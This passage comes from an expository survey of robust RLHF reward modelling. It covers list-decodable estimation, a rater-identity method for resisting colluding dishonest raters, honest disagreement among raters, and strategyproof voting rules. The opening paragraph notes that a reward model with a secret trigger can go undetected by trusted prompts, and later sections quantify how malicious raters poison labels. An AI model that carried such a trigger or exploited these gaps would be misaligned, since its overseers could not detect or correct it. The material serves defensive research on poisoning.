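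The answer chosen from the list can be no more accurate than the best one on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the result was poor even after trusted data was used to pick the best candidate. It also lists how best to combine a few trusted points with many untrusted ones as an open problem. The trusted data must also cover the behaviour in question, because two reward models that differ only when a secret trigger appears will give the same scores to every trusted prompt without the trigger.

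### Knowing who gave each label

Labels are more informative if the developer knows which ones came from the same person. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard learner can have needlessly high regret if it treats feedback from several imperfect sources as coming from one ideal rater. In the proof, the differences between the sources and the ideal rater have the same effect as an attacker's corruption.

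Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use the raters' identities to find the best items in a large collection, even if most raters are dishonest and work together. Their method has four steps:

1. Each rater scores a random selection of items. The manager then scores a few random items personally, after the raters have finished, so that attackers can't adapt to the manager's scores.
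2. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would put at the top, including items the rater never saw. It assumes that the raters follow only a few distinct patterns, and it gives every rater the same number of top places, so that nobody gains influence by praising everything.
3. Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form one large group. If they make up a share h of all raters, there can be at most 1/h separate groups of that size.
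4. The manager's scores show which raters' choices are best, and the algorithm combines those.

Without the manager's own scores, the method can't work when fewer than half of the raters are reliable, because dishonest raters could rate the way reliable raters do but with the items shuffled.

Neither the raters nor the manager must each score more items as the dataset grows, if the number of raters grows with it. To find the top share q of the items with an average loss in quality of at most t, when a share h of the raters is reliable, each rater must score about 1/(q·h³·t⁴) items and the manager about log(1/(qht))/(qt²), leaving out constants. If h is 90%, q is 20% and t is 0.2, these formulas give about 4,300 scores per rater and 400 for the manager. If h is 50%, q is 10% and t is 0.1, they give about 800,000 and 5,300. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of scores per rater could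 probably be reduced, while the manager's number is already close to the minimum.

This method picks good items using numerical scores, so it would need adapting to train a reward model on comparisons. It also assumes that reliable raters make independent mistakes. If many honest raters share a preference for long answers, they may form a group of their own. The method counts raters as reliable if they rank the items roughly as the manager does.

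### When honest raters disagree

The theorems assume a single true reward r*, and any departure from it counts as noise or corruption. Mandal and colleagues use the same share ε for "an adversarial attack or noisy human preferences". Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of the errors their method treats as outliers. Under these definitions, a rater who sincerely dislikes what most people like is part of the corrupted share.

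Defences therefore affect dissenters and attackers alike. If 30% of raters prefer one kind of answer and the rest prefer another, a majority vote of five raters records the minority's choice only 16% of the time. The check on individual raters would flag anyone who agrees with the reviewer less than half the time, including honest people with different values.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities:

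- In the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. A label that the developer disagrees with is simply wrong, so comparing labels with the developer's own is a valid check.
- In the evidence model, raters provide information about something else, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive. On factual questions, agreement between raters is a sign of accuracy. On public opinion, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.
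- In the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Neither the developer's labels nor agreement between raters is a valid check, since the raters are setting the standard.

Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate questions and choosing a model for each. Raters with medical training could provide evidence on doses, for example, while a representative sample of the public decides how the system should discuss politics.

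The raters' role also determines what ε means. An audit of medical labels can measure ε, because a reviewer can look up the right dose. On a political question under the authority model, a sincere vote can't be false, so an attacker would cast illegitimate votes through fake accounts or bribery. Reviewing the labels wouldn't detect this, so the developer would have to check that each account belongs to a different person and that the sample is representative.

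Disagreement among honest raters also makes malicious raters harder to detect, although malicious raters who stay within the honest range have less effect. Suppose honest raters pick a neutral answer over a flattering one 55% of the time on average, with individual raters ranging from 40% to 70%. If 5% of raters are malicious and always pick the flattering answer, the neutral answer's recorded share falls to about 52%, but checks on individual raters would expose them. If they instead pick the neutral answer 40% of the time to avoid detection, its share falls only to about 54%.

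### Raters who want to change the result

Some raters who aren't saboteurs still exaggerate their views to influence the model. Suppose four raters, labeling truthfully, would choose answer B over answer A 60% of the time, and a fifth would choose A 60% of the time. A would then get 44% of the pooled labels. If the fifth rater instead chooses A every time, A's share rises to 52% and it wins.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. One such rule is to hold a vote on each question the model will face, counting only which answer each person prefers and not how strongly. In the example, A gets one vote out of five whether or not the fifth rater exaggerates.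 Another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from reported preferences and do not model how these are estimated from noisy labels. They contrast this approach with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), who propose Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof learning method, for cases where people manipulate the comparison labels themselves.

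These rules remove the incentive to lie, but a rater who wants harmful answers can truthfully say so. The rules do limit such a rater's influence. In a vote on each question, malicious raters can change the result only where the honest votes are nearly tied. Under random dictatorship, if 5% of raters are malicious, there is a 5% chance that one of them decides everything, so the expected loss is proportional to the malicious share ε.
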